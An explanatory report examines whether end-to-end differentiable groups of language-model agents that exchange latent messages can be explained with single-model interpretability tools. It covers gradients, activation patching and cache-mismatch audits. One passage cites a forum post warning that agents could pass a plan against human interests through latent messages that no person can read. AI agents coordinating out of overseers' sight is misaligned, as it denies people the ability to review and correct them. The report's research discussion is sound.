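# Does making a group of AI agents end-to-end differentiable make it interpretable?

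## The claim and the terms it uses

An agent collective is a group of language-model agents that use one another's outputs to produce a joint result. For example, one agent may plan a program, another may write the code, and a third may check it. The agents usually send each other text, which people can read. In a newer design, they instead send latent messages, which are continuous internal representations, or long lists of numbers, that one model computes and another takes in directly. *Beyond tokens* (Liu, 2026) surveys eighteen representative works on this design, with a cut-off in mid-July 2026.

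Latent messages let engineers build a collective that is end-to-end differentiable, which means one can compute the derivative of the final output with respect to any earlier activation (any number a model computes along the way) in any agent. Engineers do this mainly to improve training. But interpretability researchers, who try to work out how a model arrives at its output, also use derivatives, and they have tools for single networks. If a differentiable collective is in effect one large network, they might be able to explain it with the same tools.

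### A reader and an answerer

Suppose two agents handle tenants' questions. One, the reader, receives the lease. The other, the answerer, receives the tenant's question, "How much notice must I give?", and a message from the reader, but not the lease. The lease requires sixty days' notice, or thirty in a special case that does not apply here. The answerer replies "thirty days". To explain the error, we need to know whether the reader picked the wrong clause, or sent the right one and the answerer mishandled it.

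Both agents run on transformers, the usual architecture for language models. The reader's model splits the lease into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up an embedding for each, a list of several thousand numbers. A stack of layers then processes these lists. A layer's output for a token is that token's hidden state at that layer. Each layer includes an attention step, which uses information from earlier tokens to update each token's list. To do this, the layer computes two more lists for each token, a key and a value. The model stores the keys and values in the KV cache so that it doesn't have to compute them again.

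The model writes by converting its last hidden state into a score for every token in its vocabulary, picking one token, appending it and repeating. When the agents communicate in text, the answerer's model converts the reader's finished sentence back into embeddings and starts its computation from those. With a latent message, the reader skips picking tokens and can send a hidden state, its KV cache, or a soft token, which is an average of many candidate tokens' embeddings weighted by their probabilities.

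Liu estimates that one chosen token carries at most 15 to 17 bits of information, while one hidden state has a raw capacity above 40,000 bits. Liu also warns that a richer representation need not hold more useful information. A KV cache is larger still. With 32 layers, and keys and values each 1,024 numbers wide, the reader would send about 65 million numbers for a lease of 1,000 tokens.

### Where the gradient stops

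The gradient of an output is the list of its derivatives: how fast the output changes for a small change in each number it depends on. Where there are many outputs as well as many inputs, the derivatives fill a matrix, the Jacobian. Write D for the embeddings of the lease, m for the reader's message and s for the answerer's score for the word "thirty". If m is continuous, the chain rule gives

∂s/∂D = (∂s/∂m) · (∂m/∂D)

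where ∂m/∂D is the Jacobian of the reader and ∂s/∂m the gradient inside the answerer. Their product is the sensitivity of the answer to every number in the lease's embeddings, across the boundary between the two agents. A Jacobian from one hidden state of 4,096 numbers to another already has nearly 17 million entries, so in practice software multiplies through it without ever writing it out.

Now suppose the reader sends text, giving "thirty" a probability of 52 per cent and "sixty" 48, and sending the likelier word. A slight change to D raises the 52 to 52.1, but the message is still "thirty", so ∂m/∂D is zero. Where the two words are equally likely, the message jumps from one to the other and the derivative does not exist. Sampling the word from these probabilities does not help, because the result is still one word or the other. The zero derivative also wrongly suggests that the lease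 has no influence on the answer. *Language Model Networks* (Wu, Wang and Yao, 2026) identifies this choice of a token as the operation that cuts off the gradient, and the paper's system, LMNet, leaves it out between models.

### The optimistic argument

The case for interpretability then runs as follows.

1. Continuous messages remove the break, because no agent has to choose a token before the next one can start.
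2. Without the break, the collective is one differentiable function from the first input to the last output.
3. The tools that explain single networks need only a differentiable function.
4. So the tools explain the collective.

Gradient attribution, the tool closest to the mathematics above, scores inputs or internal parts by the derivative of the output with respect to them. In the example, one backward pass through both models would give every token of the lease a score for its influence on "thirty".

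In activation patching, a researcher runs the system on two inputs, such as the lease and a version with a different notice period, then copies one activation from one run into the other and measures how the answer changes. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) call it the primary tool of mechanistic interpretability, the branch of the field that explains a model's behaviour by its internal parts, in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*.

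*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes circuit tracing as a method that aims to identify which internal features contributed to an output and how they affected one another. A feature is a pattern of activity that ideally stands for something a person can name. The version that Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues published at Anthropic in 2025 works on a more readable substitute for parts of the model, and this substitute has to be trained first.

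Even from these short descriptions, the claim that the tools need only a differentiable function looks doubtful. Activation patching doesn't need differentiability. It requires only access to the activations and the ability to run the models again, and a researcher can have both when the agents talk in plain text. Circuit tracing also needs named features, which differentiability doesn't supply, because a derivative with respect to an unnamed number is of little use to a reader. Differentiability seems to be the missing requirement only for gradient attribution, where it provides a score that may or may not be an explanation.

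### What would count as an explanation

*Interpreting Agentic Systems* (Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) defines interpretability in the usual way, as how well a person can understand why a model made a decision or how the model works in general. This definition is too loose to determine whether a tool has worked, but four tests make it more precise.

- The explanation is faithful: it matches what actually causes the system's behaviour.
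- It predicts the effect of interventions.
- A person can understand it.
- Someone can compute it at the size of the system in use.

An explanation can easily seem faithful when it isn't. If asked why it replied "thirty", the answerer could write a sensible paragraph about the wording of the clause that might have nothing to do with the computation. Zhu and colleagues caution against treating such self-explanations as evidence of mechanism. In *Perspectives for Direct Interpretability in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2025) point to the lack of ground-truth explanations to compare against and to known "interpretability illusions". They ask for modest claims until better evaluation exists.

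Prediction is the more practical check. If an explanation attributes the answer to one part of the reader's message, changing that part should change the answer in the way the explanation implies, and changing other parts should not. A gradient can be exactly right about tiny changes and still predict the effect of a large one badly, so faithfulness and prediction need separate tests. A mismatched message, meaning a well-formed one generated for a different example, serves as a control. *When Does Latent Communication Pay?* (2026), an audit of KV caches passed between agents, requires this control before attributing any gain to a message's content. If the answerer did just as well with the message from another tenant's lease, every explanation based on the notice clause would be wrong, however convincing its scores.

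Whether a person can understand the result depends partly on how much work it takes. According to Arora and colleagues, all circuit tracing before theirs relied on ad-hoc human interpretation, in which someone inspected the examples that activate each feature and decided what it stands for. A reader's satisfaction with an explanation is also weak evidence of understanding. Zhu and colleagues cite research in which laypeople based their trust on how accurately an explanation represented the model, while domain experts based theirs on how well it agreed with what they already believed.

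The size requirement exists because a demonstration on two small models may not carry over to a dozen large ones. An explanation that takes weeks to compute for one answer is useless to someone who has to review thousands.

An explanation can pass one of these tests and fail another. Zhu and colleagues would judge an explanation by whether it helps people predict, prevent and diagnose failures, and would give less weight to how accurately it represents the model's internals. That seems right for an operator who has to keep a service running. It seems less suitable for someone worried that a system behaves well for the wrong reasons, because a rough explanation can predict ordinary cases well and still miss those reasons.

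### Who holds which part

No single published work seems to assert all four steps of the optimistic argument. This report reconstructs the argument from claims made by people with different aims.

The builders of differentiable collectives make the first half of the claim, that a group of agents can be made end-to-end differentiable. *Learning to Communicate* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) treats the whole multi-agent process in its framework, DiffMAS, as "a single differentiable computation" so that communication and reasoning can be trained jointly. The gains it reports are in accuracy and output stability. Wu and colleagues list four advantages of LMNet: richer messages, full differentiability, communication protocols that suit machines, and learning from less supervision. They don't list interpretability, and they apply the word "interpretable" to natural language, the medium LMNet removes.

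The hope that single-model tools can explain a group of agents comes from other work. The paper that comes closest to arguing for this is a position paper by Lee, Lauscher and Albrecht (2025), *Towards Ethical Multi-Agent Systems of Large Language Models*, which describes mechanistic interpretability as "uniquely suited" to these systems. They argue that failures such as groupthink arise from information flowing between agents, so they can't be understood by examining each agent alone. They propose activation patching, circuit discovery and intervention experiments across agents. In their illustration, two agents persuade each other to exclude a group from a forum, and the cause is an attention head (one of the units that carry out the attention step) that copies the other agent's last harmful token. The agents exchange ordinary text, and the proposal does not require a derivative to pass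 through the message. They also acknowledge that the analysis becomes computationally demanding for large populations of agents.

Poupart and colleagues made a similar case earlier for multi-agent reinforcement learning, where agents learn by trial and reward. They recommend much the same tools for trained agents, but they are less hopeful about interpreting learned messages than messages in natural language. They write that decoding learned communication "becomes harder" and may amount to looking for patterns or aligning the agents' internal spaces.

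A halfway option is to keep text between agents and take gradients only inside each one, so that no gradient has to cross a token choice. *GBC* (Yang, Alrabah and colleagues, 2026) uses these gradients to score how strongly each agent's text influenced the next agent's output. It then chains the scores into an attribution graph, whose weighted edges represent how much one output influenced another. The aim is to find which agent caused an error and improve its prompt. If scores of this kind are good enough, the case for giving up text to gain interpretability is considerably weaker.

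Giving up text also makes the agents' messages harder for people to read. Liu describes latent messages as opaque vectors that need extra tooling to interpret, and prefers natural language wherever people have to review what agents pass on. A forum post, *Persistent Latent Misalignment, a new dimension of misalignment?*, goes further and warns that a plan against human interests could pass from agent to agent without appearing in words. The post presents this as a possibility that nobody has studied, and has no experiment to support it. It is still the plainest statement of the opposite view, that the change that lets gradients flow between agents also removes the text a person could have read. For the optimistic view to hold, the tools must more than make up for that loss.

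### The case against carrying the tools over

Some researchers doubt that methods built for single models suit agentic systems, whatever form the messages take. Zhu and colleagues illustrate this with SHAP, a method that credits each part of a system with its average contribution over all combinations of parts. The lease example has two agents and so four combinations. If the answerer cannot guess the notice period unaided, only the two agents together produce a right answer. SHAP then gives each agent half the credit on every question, which doesn't help locate a fault.

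Zhu and colleagues' broader complaint is that explanations of components do not add up to an explanation of the system. A saliency map over pixels, attention weights over tokens and a log of tool calls have no common unit. An error can also surface long after the step that caused it, and a busy service runs many overlapping requests at once. In a differentiable collective, the derivative of the final output is a common unit, and it can be traced back through every earlier step inside the function. The complaint about separate explanations is therefore much weaker against a method that scores all the agents in one pass. Zhu and colleagues also claim that some failures emerge only from the interaction of the parts. This is harder to dismiss, because a person with a complete list of sensitivities may still be unable to say what went wrong.

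In *Toward Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Agents*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues make a more specific objection about single agents that act over many steps. They argue that successful circuit discovery has relied on three assumptions: that a small set of components or positions is responsible for the behaviour, that conditions stay fixed so that two runs are comparable, and that everything relevant happens inside the model. They tested the first assumption on a web agent that tried to use nonexistent page elements in 32.6 per cent of 2,071 actions. Their best adjustment to the model's internal components repaired 8.9 per cent of those errors and spoiled 2.4 per cent of the valid actions. They conclude that the fault is spread over many components. The test covered one seven-billion-parameter model and one kind of error, so it cannot show that the method fails on agents in general, but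 if the method had found the cause, the adjustment should have repaired more of the errors.

Part of this does not apply to the reader and the answerer, because they process one lease and one question, nothing outside them changes during the run, and a researcher can repeat it exactly. For any pair of models, it is still an open question whether a few components carry the error. The exemption ends, however, as soon as the reader looks up a statute on a website or runs code. No one can compute a derivative for the website, so the collective is no longer one differentiable function, even if every message between its agents is continuous.

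## How agents are joined so that gradients can pass

Researchers began training agents through their messages in 2016, when the agents were small networks that learned to cooperate in games and puzzles. In DIAL, by Foerster, Assael and colleagues, one agent sends another a real number during training. The gradient of the receiver's error passes back through that number into the sender, adjusting what it learns to send. After training, DIAL turns the number into a discrete signal, so gradients can no longer pass through it. CommNet, by Sukhbaatar, Szlam and Fergus, keeps the messages continuous both during and after training. Each agent receives the average of the other agents' hidden states, and backpropagation (the standard way to compute gradients backwards from an output) trains the whole group. *The Five Ws of Multi-Agent Communication* (Chen et al., 2026) surveys the field from multi-agent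 reinforcement learning to language models.

Language-model agents already communicate in text, so engineers have to decide how much of that text to replace. They use four main kinds of link between agents, and each affects the gradient differently.

### Text, soft tokens, hidden states and caches

With sampled text, the derivative in a single run is zero or undefined, as the lease example showed, but the average over many runs has a useful derivative. Suppose the answerer wrongly replies "thirty" 95 per cent of the time when the reader's message is "thirty", and 5 per cent of the time when it is "sixty". If the reader writes "thirty" with probability p, the chance of the wrong answer is 0.05 + 0.9p, so its derivative with respect to p is 0.9. Reinforcement learning estimates such derivatives by trying many messages and comparing the results. That works for training, but someone who has to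 explain one wrong answer needs to know about that run, not the average.

A soft token avoids the choice by averaging the candidates. Du, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space*, cite work by Pham and colleagues from 2023 as an example. If only "thirty" and "sixty" are in play, the message is

m = p·E(thirty) + (1 − p)·E(sixty)

where E gives a word's embedding. Let z be the difference between the two words' raw scores, from which the model computes p. Then

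∂m/∂z = p(1 − p)·(E(thirty) − E(sixty))

The factor p(1 − p) is about 0.25 at p = 0.52 and about 0.01 at p = 0.99, so a soft token passes very little gradient when the model strongly favours one word. *Recursive Multi-Agent Systems* (Zou, Pan and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result about text-based links under stated assumptions. If the entropy of the prediction, a measure of its uncertainty, is at most ε, the derivative across the link is at most of order ε.

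Their own system, RecursiveMAS, sends hidden states instead. A small trained module converts a hidden state h into something the model can take as an input embedding:

R(h) = h + W₂σ(W₁h)

Here W₁ and W₂ are matrices of trained weights and σ is a smooth function. The derivative of the plain h term is the identity matrix, so the gradient can pass back directly as well as through the weights. A model can apply R to its own last hidden state and use the result as its next input, instead of the word it just picked, which it would normally use. This is called a latent step, and a model can take many in a row. Between agents, another matrix multiplies h so that the two models' hidden states can differ in width.

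Even when agents send hidden states, the gradient's path may be broken, because the sender may have picked words while computing them. In Interlat, the system of Du and colleagues, the sender first writes a plan in ordinary words. It then sends the last-layer hidden states it computed while writing, each of which depends on the words before it. If the reader has written "the notice period is thirty", its next hidden state depends on the lease both directly, through attention, and through the choice of "thirty". The derivative follows only the direct route and treats the word as fixed. It is correct for changes too small to alter the word, but it omits the choice of "thirty", where the error occurred. A compressed version of Interlat avoids this by using a separately trained sender that feeds its own hidden states back as inputs instead of picking words. Its message can be as short as eight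 positions.

The fourth kind of link passes the sender's KV cache to the receiver. Zou, Yang and colleagues use it in LatentMAS, the system they present in *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems*. The sender takes latent steps and passes on its whole cache, including the entries for its input. The receiver, which runs the same model, puts this cache in front of its own and continues. *Receiver-Conditioned Latent Communication gives 94% CacheBack* (2026) reports that LatentMAS's average accuracy is 2.8 to 4.6 percentage points higher than with text communication, at about four times the speed.

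At each attention step, the receiver compares a list of numbers called a query, q, with every stored key kᵢ. The comparison yields weights aᵢ that sum to one, and the output is the weighted average of the values, o = Σ aᵢvᵢ. For one of the sender's entries, with d the length of a key,

∂o/∂vᵢ = aᵢ·I

∂o/∂kᵢ = aᵢ·(vᵢ − o)qᵀ/√d

Both derivatives are proportional to aᵢ, so an entry that the receiver gives almost no weight gets almost no gradient through that step. A cache also connects the two models at every layer, while the kind of hidden-state link described above connects the sender's last layer to the receiver's input.

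To join two caches, *Agent Primitives* (2026) renumbers the positions so that the combined cache forms one continuous sequence. In models that mark a position by rotating the key, the renumbering is a fixed rotation, and gradients pass through it. The method assumes that both agents have the same parameters and number positions in the same way. *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026) points out that different models generally need some alignment first. In Cache-to-Cache, which Liu describes, a small trained module blends the sender's cache into the receiver's.

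### LMNet

LMNet, which Wu and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, applies the hidden-state link to a whole network of models. Write E for a model's embedding layer, T for its stack of transformer layers and D for the final layer that picks tokens. Two models in a row then compute

D₂ ∘ T₂ ∘ E₂ ∘ D₁ ∘ T₁ ∘ E₁

where the rightmost part acts first. The gradient stops at D₁, so LMNet removes D₁ and E₂ and leaves D₂ ∘ T₂ ∘ T₁ ∘ E₁. But T₂ learned to process the embeddings of real words, and the output of another model looks quite different. Wu and colleagues therefore insert a trainable edge module on each connection, built like a single transformer layer.

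They arrange the stripped models in layers, and each one sends its output to every model in the next layer:

Xⱼ⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾ = vⱼ⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾( Σᵢ eᵢⱼ⁽ˡ⁾(Xᵢ⁽ˡ⁾) )

Xᵢ⁽ˡ⁾ is the sequence of vectors that model i in layer l produces, eᵢⱼ⁽ˡ⁾ is the edge module from model i to model j in the next layer, and vⱼ⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾ is model j without its embedding and output layers. Each model receives the sum of its incoming messages. Every operation in the formula has a derivative, so one backward pass can carry gradients to any vector in the network.

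The main network has five layers with 1, 4, 4, 4 and 1 models. All fourteen are copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with half a billion parameters, and they share one set of weights. The forty edge modules between them each have their own weights, which brings the total to 1.1 billion parameters. There are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 routes from the first model to the last, and the gradient sums the contributions of all of them, so you can't tell from an input word's score which models carried its influence. Training first updated only the edge modules, then all the weights together.

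LMNet scored 50.3 per cent on GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics problems, compared with 41.6 per cent for a single prompted Qwen2.5-0.5B. The gain was larger on MATH, a harder set (19.5 to 38.8), and very small on the graduate-level science questions of GPQA (24.8 to 25.6). When Wu and colleagues fine-tuned the single model on the same data, it scored 41.8 on GSM8K. Taking a vote over sixteen attempts by the single model gave 43.5. So neither the extra data nor running the model more often accounts for the gain.

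The gain depends on having enough training data. A smaller network of four copies scored 50.8 per cent on GSM8K when its training set included 93,700 additional mathematics examples. When trained only on GSM8K's 7,470 training problems, it scored 30.9 per cent, well below the single prompted model.

LMNet is the clearest case of a fully differentiable group of language models, but it is not much like a group of agents. The whole network runs once for each token of the answer, and no model in the middle writes a whole message before passing it on. Wu and colleagues attribute the current gain to more computation at run time, with each model taking on some function through training. They describe LMNet as a network of language-model modules and leave the exchange of whole messages to future work. In the lease example, the reader finishes its message before the answerer starts, and LMNet's results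 don't show how well a differentiable version of that arrangement would work.

### Existence, records and training

LMNet's builders trained it through its links, but people can take a system's derivatives without having trained it that way. The derivative may exist mathematically even if the software doesn't keep the record needed to compute it, and the software may keep that record even if nobody used it for training. People often use the word "differentiable" without distinguishing these properties.

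A gradient can exist between two agents even when nothing is trained. LatentMAS is presented as training-free, and nothing is trained for the link between its agents. But its latent steps and the cache it passes between agents are continuous, so the receiver's first output scores still have a derivative with respect to the sender's activations.

To compute that derivative, software such as PyTorch has to record each operation in a computation graph as the models run, then work backwards through the graph. Programs that only generate answers usually turn the recording off to save memory. A programmer can also detach a message, which passes on its numbers without the record of how they were computed. Neither changes the answer, so someone watching the system run wouldn't notice that the graph was missing. Someone with the weights and inputs can usually repeat the run with recording on, but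 this isn't possible for a customer who can only reach the model through a company's interface.

A frozen model's weights stay the same during training, but gradients can still pass through its activations to whatever comes before it. In Interlat's compression stage, Du and colleagues freeze the receiver, measure the error in its predictions, and use the gradient to update only the sender. In RecursiveMAS, Zou and colleagues freeze all the language models and train the links between them. They state that the software preserves the computation graph through every round of the agents' loop.

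Even then, the computation that supplied the training gradient may differ from the one the system performs in use. *Principled Thoughts for Latent Recursive LLM Systems* (Seddik and Fard, 2026), which builds on RecursiveMAS, describes such a difference in its own setup. During training, the sender processes a correct, ready-made text in one pass, and its hidden states at the positions of that text become the message. In use there is no such text, so the sender takes latent steps instead. A researcher who wants to explain an actual answer therefore has to differentiate the run with the latent steps rather than the training run.

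Training through a link also does not ensure that the message holds much of what the receiver needs. Seddik and Fard explain that when the receiver can solve a problem unaided, its error is already small, so hardly any gradient reaches the message. They found that training on the final answer alone, even with an unbroken gradient, produced messages that were similar for different questions and contained irrelevant material from the sender's input. Adding terms to the training objective that reward properties of the message itself, such as staying distinct from the messages for other questions, raised accuracy by 3.5 percentage points on average in their multi-agent systems.

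### What DiffMAS differentiates

DiffMAS, the framework that aims to train communication and reasoning jointly, applies training to relayed caches. Its four agents, a planner, a critic, a refiner and a solver, work in sequence on the same underlying model. Write Cₖ for the cache after agent k and pₖ for that agent's prompt, which includes the question. Each of the first three agents acts as an operator Fₖ, which takes the cache so far, performs latent steps and adds its own entries at the end:

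Cₖ = [Cₖ₋₁ ; Fₖ(Cₖ₋₁, pₖ)]

The solver then writes the answer in text from C₃ and its own prompt. The system is a composition of these stages. No agent overwrites another's entries, so the solver can use the planner's entries both directly and through what the critic and the refiner derived from them. The paper's appendix contains a formal argument about how this affects the size of the gradient.

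On AIME 2024, a small test of thirty competition problems in mathematics, accuracy with the model Qwen3-8B rose sharply, from 50.0 per cent (fifteen problems) to 76.7 per cent (twenty-three). Accuracy varied with the number of latent steps, and was 76.7 per cent with ten steps, 63.3 with forty and 73.3 with a hundred. With a larger model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, the improvement over a single agent was one problem on AIME 2024 and none on AIME 2025.

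A comparison with text is a better test of the latent link. When the developers fine-tuned the model on the same data but let the agents communicate in words, it scored 76.7 per cent on AIME 2024, matching the latent version. The latent version scored higher on GPQA-Diamond, a difficult subset of GPQA (60.1 against 53.5 per cent), and on AIME 2025 (56.7 against 50.0 per cent). The best-known gain, on AIME 2024, therefore does not depend on the latent link, though some of the other gains may.

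The paper gives two accounts of which agents the gradients reach. In both, the original model stays frozen and training changes only its LoRA weights, small matrices added to the frozen model. According to the main text, gradients pass through all the stages. The appendix on training also describes gradients travelling through the latent pathway, so that earlier agents can adapt what they encode and later agents can adapt how they interpret it. But according to a figure caption, the earlier agents run without gradient updates, and only the final agent's LoRA weights are trained.

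The difference matters because the caches also depend on the LoRA weights if the earlier agents use them. Write L for the error in the solver's answer, θ for the LoRA weights and C for the cache that the solver receives. The full derivative is then

dL/dθ = ∂L/∂θ + (∂L/∂C)·(dC/dθ)

where ∂L/∂θ holds the cache fixed. That part teaches the solver to use whatever cache arrives. The product (∂L/∂C)·(dC/dθ) teaches the earlier agents to produce a better one. The appendix implies that training uses the whole expression, and the caption implies that it uses only ∂L/∂θ.

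The earlier agents could improve even if the caption is right. If all four agents load the same LoRA weights, an update meant for the solver also changes the caches that the other three produce in the next run. Improvement in the earlier agents would therefore not prove that a gradient had passed between agents.

The published experiments don't show whether the developers differentiated through the earlier agents as well as the solver. In one experiment, the agents produced their caches independently and the software joined them afterwards. Accuracy on AIME 2024 fell to 60.0 per cent, but the change affected what each agent could see as well as how it learned. In another, replacing some agents' latent steps with zeros during training lowered accuracy to 70.0 per cent, a loss of two problems, which shows at most that the entries are useful. A direct test would be to train the system twice,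 once with the caches detached. The training code would also show whether gradients reached the earlier agents, since it must either record their operations or skip them. From the paper alone, we can safely conclude only that the developers differentiated the solver's error with respect to the LoRA weights inside the solver.

This uncertainty matters less for interpretability than one might expect. The latent steps and the relayed cache are continuous either way, so a researcher with the weights could rerun all four agents with recording on and compute derivatives through them. The uncertainty does affect what those derivatives describe, since training may have shaped the messages for the solver, or the solver may only have learned to use them.

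### Where the chain still breaks

In the systems above, the final agent still writes its answer as text, so the derivative of a later word's score is computed with the earlier words held fixed, as with Interlat's plan. This makes no difference for a one-word answer such as "thirty". But DiffMAS prompts its solver to reason step by step, and on the AIME problems the output can be up to 32,768 tokens long. The planner's cache may matter mainly because it affects which method the solver picks in its first few sentences. The derivative of the final answer with respect to that cache leaves out this influence, because those sentences are held fixed. Single language models that reason in text have the same problem, and joining agents by continuous messages does not remove it.

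Tool calls also break the gradient path. One arrangement of RecursiveMAS includes an agent that can run Python code or search the web. An engineer could write a differentiable version of a simple calculator, but the agent would still call it by picking characters one at a time. Du and colleagues left tools and retrieval out of their experiments to make the effect of the latent messages easier to measure, so their system is simpler than many that people use.

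In retrieval, gradients can't pass through the step that selects a document. Suppose the reader agent must find the tenant's lease among five hundred. It computes a similarity score for each lease and takes the one with the highest score. The scores change smoothly, but a tiny change in them almost never alters which lease ranks first. If the reader retrieves the wrong lease, gradient attribution will still assign a score to every word of it, but those attribution scores won't explain why the reader chose that lease.

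Hard routing, which sends a question to only one agent, has the same effect. A similar all-or-nothing choice can occur inside a latent link. CacheBack, the method of *Receiver-Conditioned Latent Communication gives 94% CacheBack*, uses the receiver's query to select which positions of the sender's cache to send, and can shrink the message more than a hundredfold. Gradients can pass through the positions it keeps, but not through the choice of positions. *Cache Merging as a Convergent Replicated State for Multi-Agent Latent Reasoning* (2026) combines caches as a set and absorbs duplicates, and its test for a duplicate is also all-or-nothing. A designer could replace such choices with a weighted mixture of all the options, but the system would then have to run every agent or send every position.

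Gradients also can't pass through a person. The answerer might ask the tenant whether the special case applies, or a manager might correct a draft before it goes out. The tenant's reply has no derivative with respect to the wording of the question.

A researcher can still compute derivatives between breaks in the gradient by holding the tool's result or the tenant's reply fixed. To learn how the reply affected the answer, they can replace it with another and rerun the remaining steps.

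## Activation patching across agents

Replacing a tool's result and rerunning the later steps is a simple case of activation patching. Researchers more often apply the method to numbers inside a model. For example, finding which part of the reader's message led the answerer to reply "thirty" takes four steps.

1. In the clean run, both agents process the actual lease, and the software stores their activations. The answerer replies "thirty".
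2. In the altered run, they process a slightly different lease. We could change the special case from thirty days to sixty, so that the lease gives sixty days throughout. The answerer now replies "sixty", and the software stores these activations too.
3. For the replacement, the agents process the actual lease again, but the software overwrites one activation with its counterpart from the altered run. This might be the entry for one token at layer 20 of the reader's cache. The models then recompute everything that depends on it.
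4. For the measurement, we compare the new output with the clean one.

Researchers usually measure the difference between two words' scores, because a replacement can have a large effect without changing the chosen word. For example, the score for "sixty" minus the score for "thirty" might be −1 in the clean run and +3 in the altered run. A replacement that raises this difference from −1 to +2 closes three of the four points between the runs, or 75 per cent.

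Patching can also start from the altered run and copy in a clean activation, as *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) describes. Removing a clean activation tests whether the behaviour depends on it, while restoring one tests whether it is enough to bring the behaviour back. The two tests can give very different results when agents duplicate each other's work.

The two inputs have to line up token by token, or the software will copy an activation into the wrong place. For *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts*, Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2026) wrote 45 sets of short Python programs in which a comment or a name might contradict the code. They chose each change so that all four of their models split it into the same number of tokens. When they patched one layer and one token at a time, the changed words mattered most in the early layers, a few intermediate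 tokens in the middle layers, and the end of the prompt in the late layers. They also repeat a caution from earlier work that patching gives evidence only for the chosen inputs and measure, and does not fully explain how the model works.

We would learn nothing new from replacing the whole message between the reader and the answerer. The answerer gets information about the lease only through that message, so with the altered message it would behave just as it did in the altered run. Replacement is informative when it covers only part of the message, or when the receiver has another source for the answer.

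Patching does not require a derivative, so it also works when the agents exchange ordinary text. *Not Just RLHF* (2026) applies it to a model that saw other agents' written answers, up to four of which were wrong. The experiment patched the model at ten layers, with 400 questions in each condition, and measured how much of the correct answer's lost probability returned. In every condition where the other answers had swayed the model, the recovery rose between layers 14 and 18. When all the other agents were right, there was almost nothing to recover. The experiment located the effect inside the receiving model even though the agents were linked by text, but it did not trace the wrong answers back into the agents that wrote them.

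### Replaying a transcript

When agents communicate in text, researchers can also change what one agent wrote and rerun the agents after it. This text version of patching is called counterfactual replay. In *AgenTracer*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) corrected steps in failed runs to find the decisive error, and inserted errors into successful runs. This gave them more than 2,000 examples labelled with the responsible agent and step, which they used to train a model to find such errors. They report that leading reasoning models generally located the error correctly less than 10 per cent of the time.

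*Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) points out that someone reading a transcript can't distinguish a cause of failure from something that occurs alongside it. One earlier study, for example, found that agents often failed to check their work in successful runs too. The paper recommends restoring the agent to the same state, changing only the part of its history blamed for the failure, and rerunning it. If the researcher regenerates the whole run instead, the steps before the change may also come out differently.

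Agents that sample their words can also succeed on a second attempt by chance, without any correction. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) therefore redoes one step and measures the shift in the whole distribution of outcomes. According to *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026), *ReplayRCA* (2026) compares each changed action with a rerun of the original one, which serves as a placebo. *ReplayRCA* also warns that a change that repairs a failure may not be at its earliest cause. In the lease example, changing the answerer's last word to "sixty" would always repair the answer, even if the reader had made the mistake.

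Latent messages allow finer replacements than this, down to one layer's entry for one token. If the sender takes latent steps without sampling, its message will also be the same each time. But a researcher can't write a KV cache by hand the way they can type "sixty" into a text message, so the replacement has to come from another run or from an artificial source. The choice of source largely determines what the experiment measures.

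### The right cache and the wrong one

In *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, published in August 2026, Cheng, Das and Ramnath test whether a receiver uses the content of the cache it gets or would do as well with any cache. Most of their experiments use LatentMAS. They kept the receiver and its prompt fixed and supplied different caches of the same size:

- the true cache, which the sender computed for the question at hand;
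- a mismatched cache, which it computed for another question in the same batch;
- a zeroed cache, in which every entry is zero;
- a random cache, whose numbers have the same mean and spread as the true ones in each layer.

The mismatched caches are the true caches paired with the wrong questions, so a drop in accuracy can't be caused by badly formed caches.

In one set of experiments, the receiver could not answer without the sender. The sender saw four invented facts (for example, that "invyqqz" keeps the signal word "zevrlel"), and the receiver had to say which of four names went with a given word. The names and words were new random strings, so the models could not have learned the facts in training. In another control, the sender read four facts of the same form that did not contain the answer.

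With the true cache, Qwen3-8B answered all 500 questions correctly in each of three runs. With the cache of irrelevant facts, it got between 117 and 126 right, about what guessing would give. With a mismatched cache, it got only 53 to 60 right, because it gave the other question's correct answer about 64 per cent of the time. Its answers therefore followed the cache's content even when that was misleading.

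Cheng and colleagues found the same large effect in five models from three families. Mistral-Nemo-12B was the weakest, scoring 84 to 86 per cent with the true cache but almost 100 per cent when it received the facts as text. It can evidently use the facts, but some are lost in the transfer.

The other experiments used ordinary benchmarks, where the receiver sees the whole question and can often solve it alone. The table shows Qwen3-8B's average accuracy in per cent. The last column is for MedQA, a set of medical exam questions.

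| Cache given to the receiver | Private facts | GSM8K | MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 100.0 | 93.7 | 75.2 |
| Mismatched | 11.1 | 93.7 | 74.8 |
| Irrelevant facts | 24.3 | – | – |
| Zeroed | 1.8 | 93.0 | 60.5 |
| Random | – | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| None | – | 93.0 | 64.2 |

On these benchmarks, the receiver did about as well with a mismatched cache as with the true one. Cheng and colleagues ran each comparison five times on 500 questions and tested whether the difference was within 2.8 percentage points, the average gain over text reported for LatentMAS. All seven combinations of a Qwen3 model and a benchmark passed. The largest difference was 1.5 points in favour of the true cache, for Qwen3-4B on GSM8K. For Mistral-Nemo-12B, they found no advantage for the true cache but could not establish that any difference was within the limit.

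The data count against two obvious ways this result could be misleading. Random caches reduced accuracy almost to zero, so the replacement probably did reach the receiver. The mismatched caches are also unlikely to have held the right answers by coincidence, since on GSM8K the two questions had the same answer in only 7 of 500 cases.

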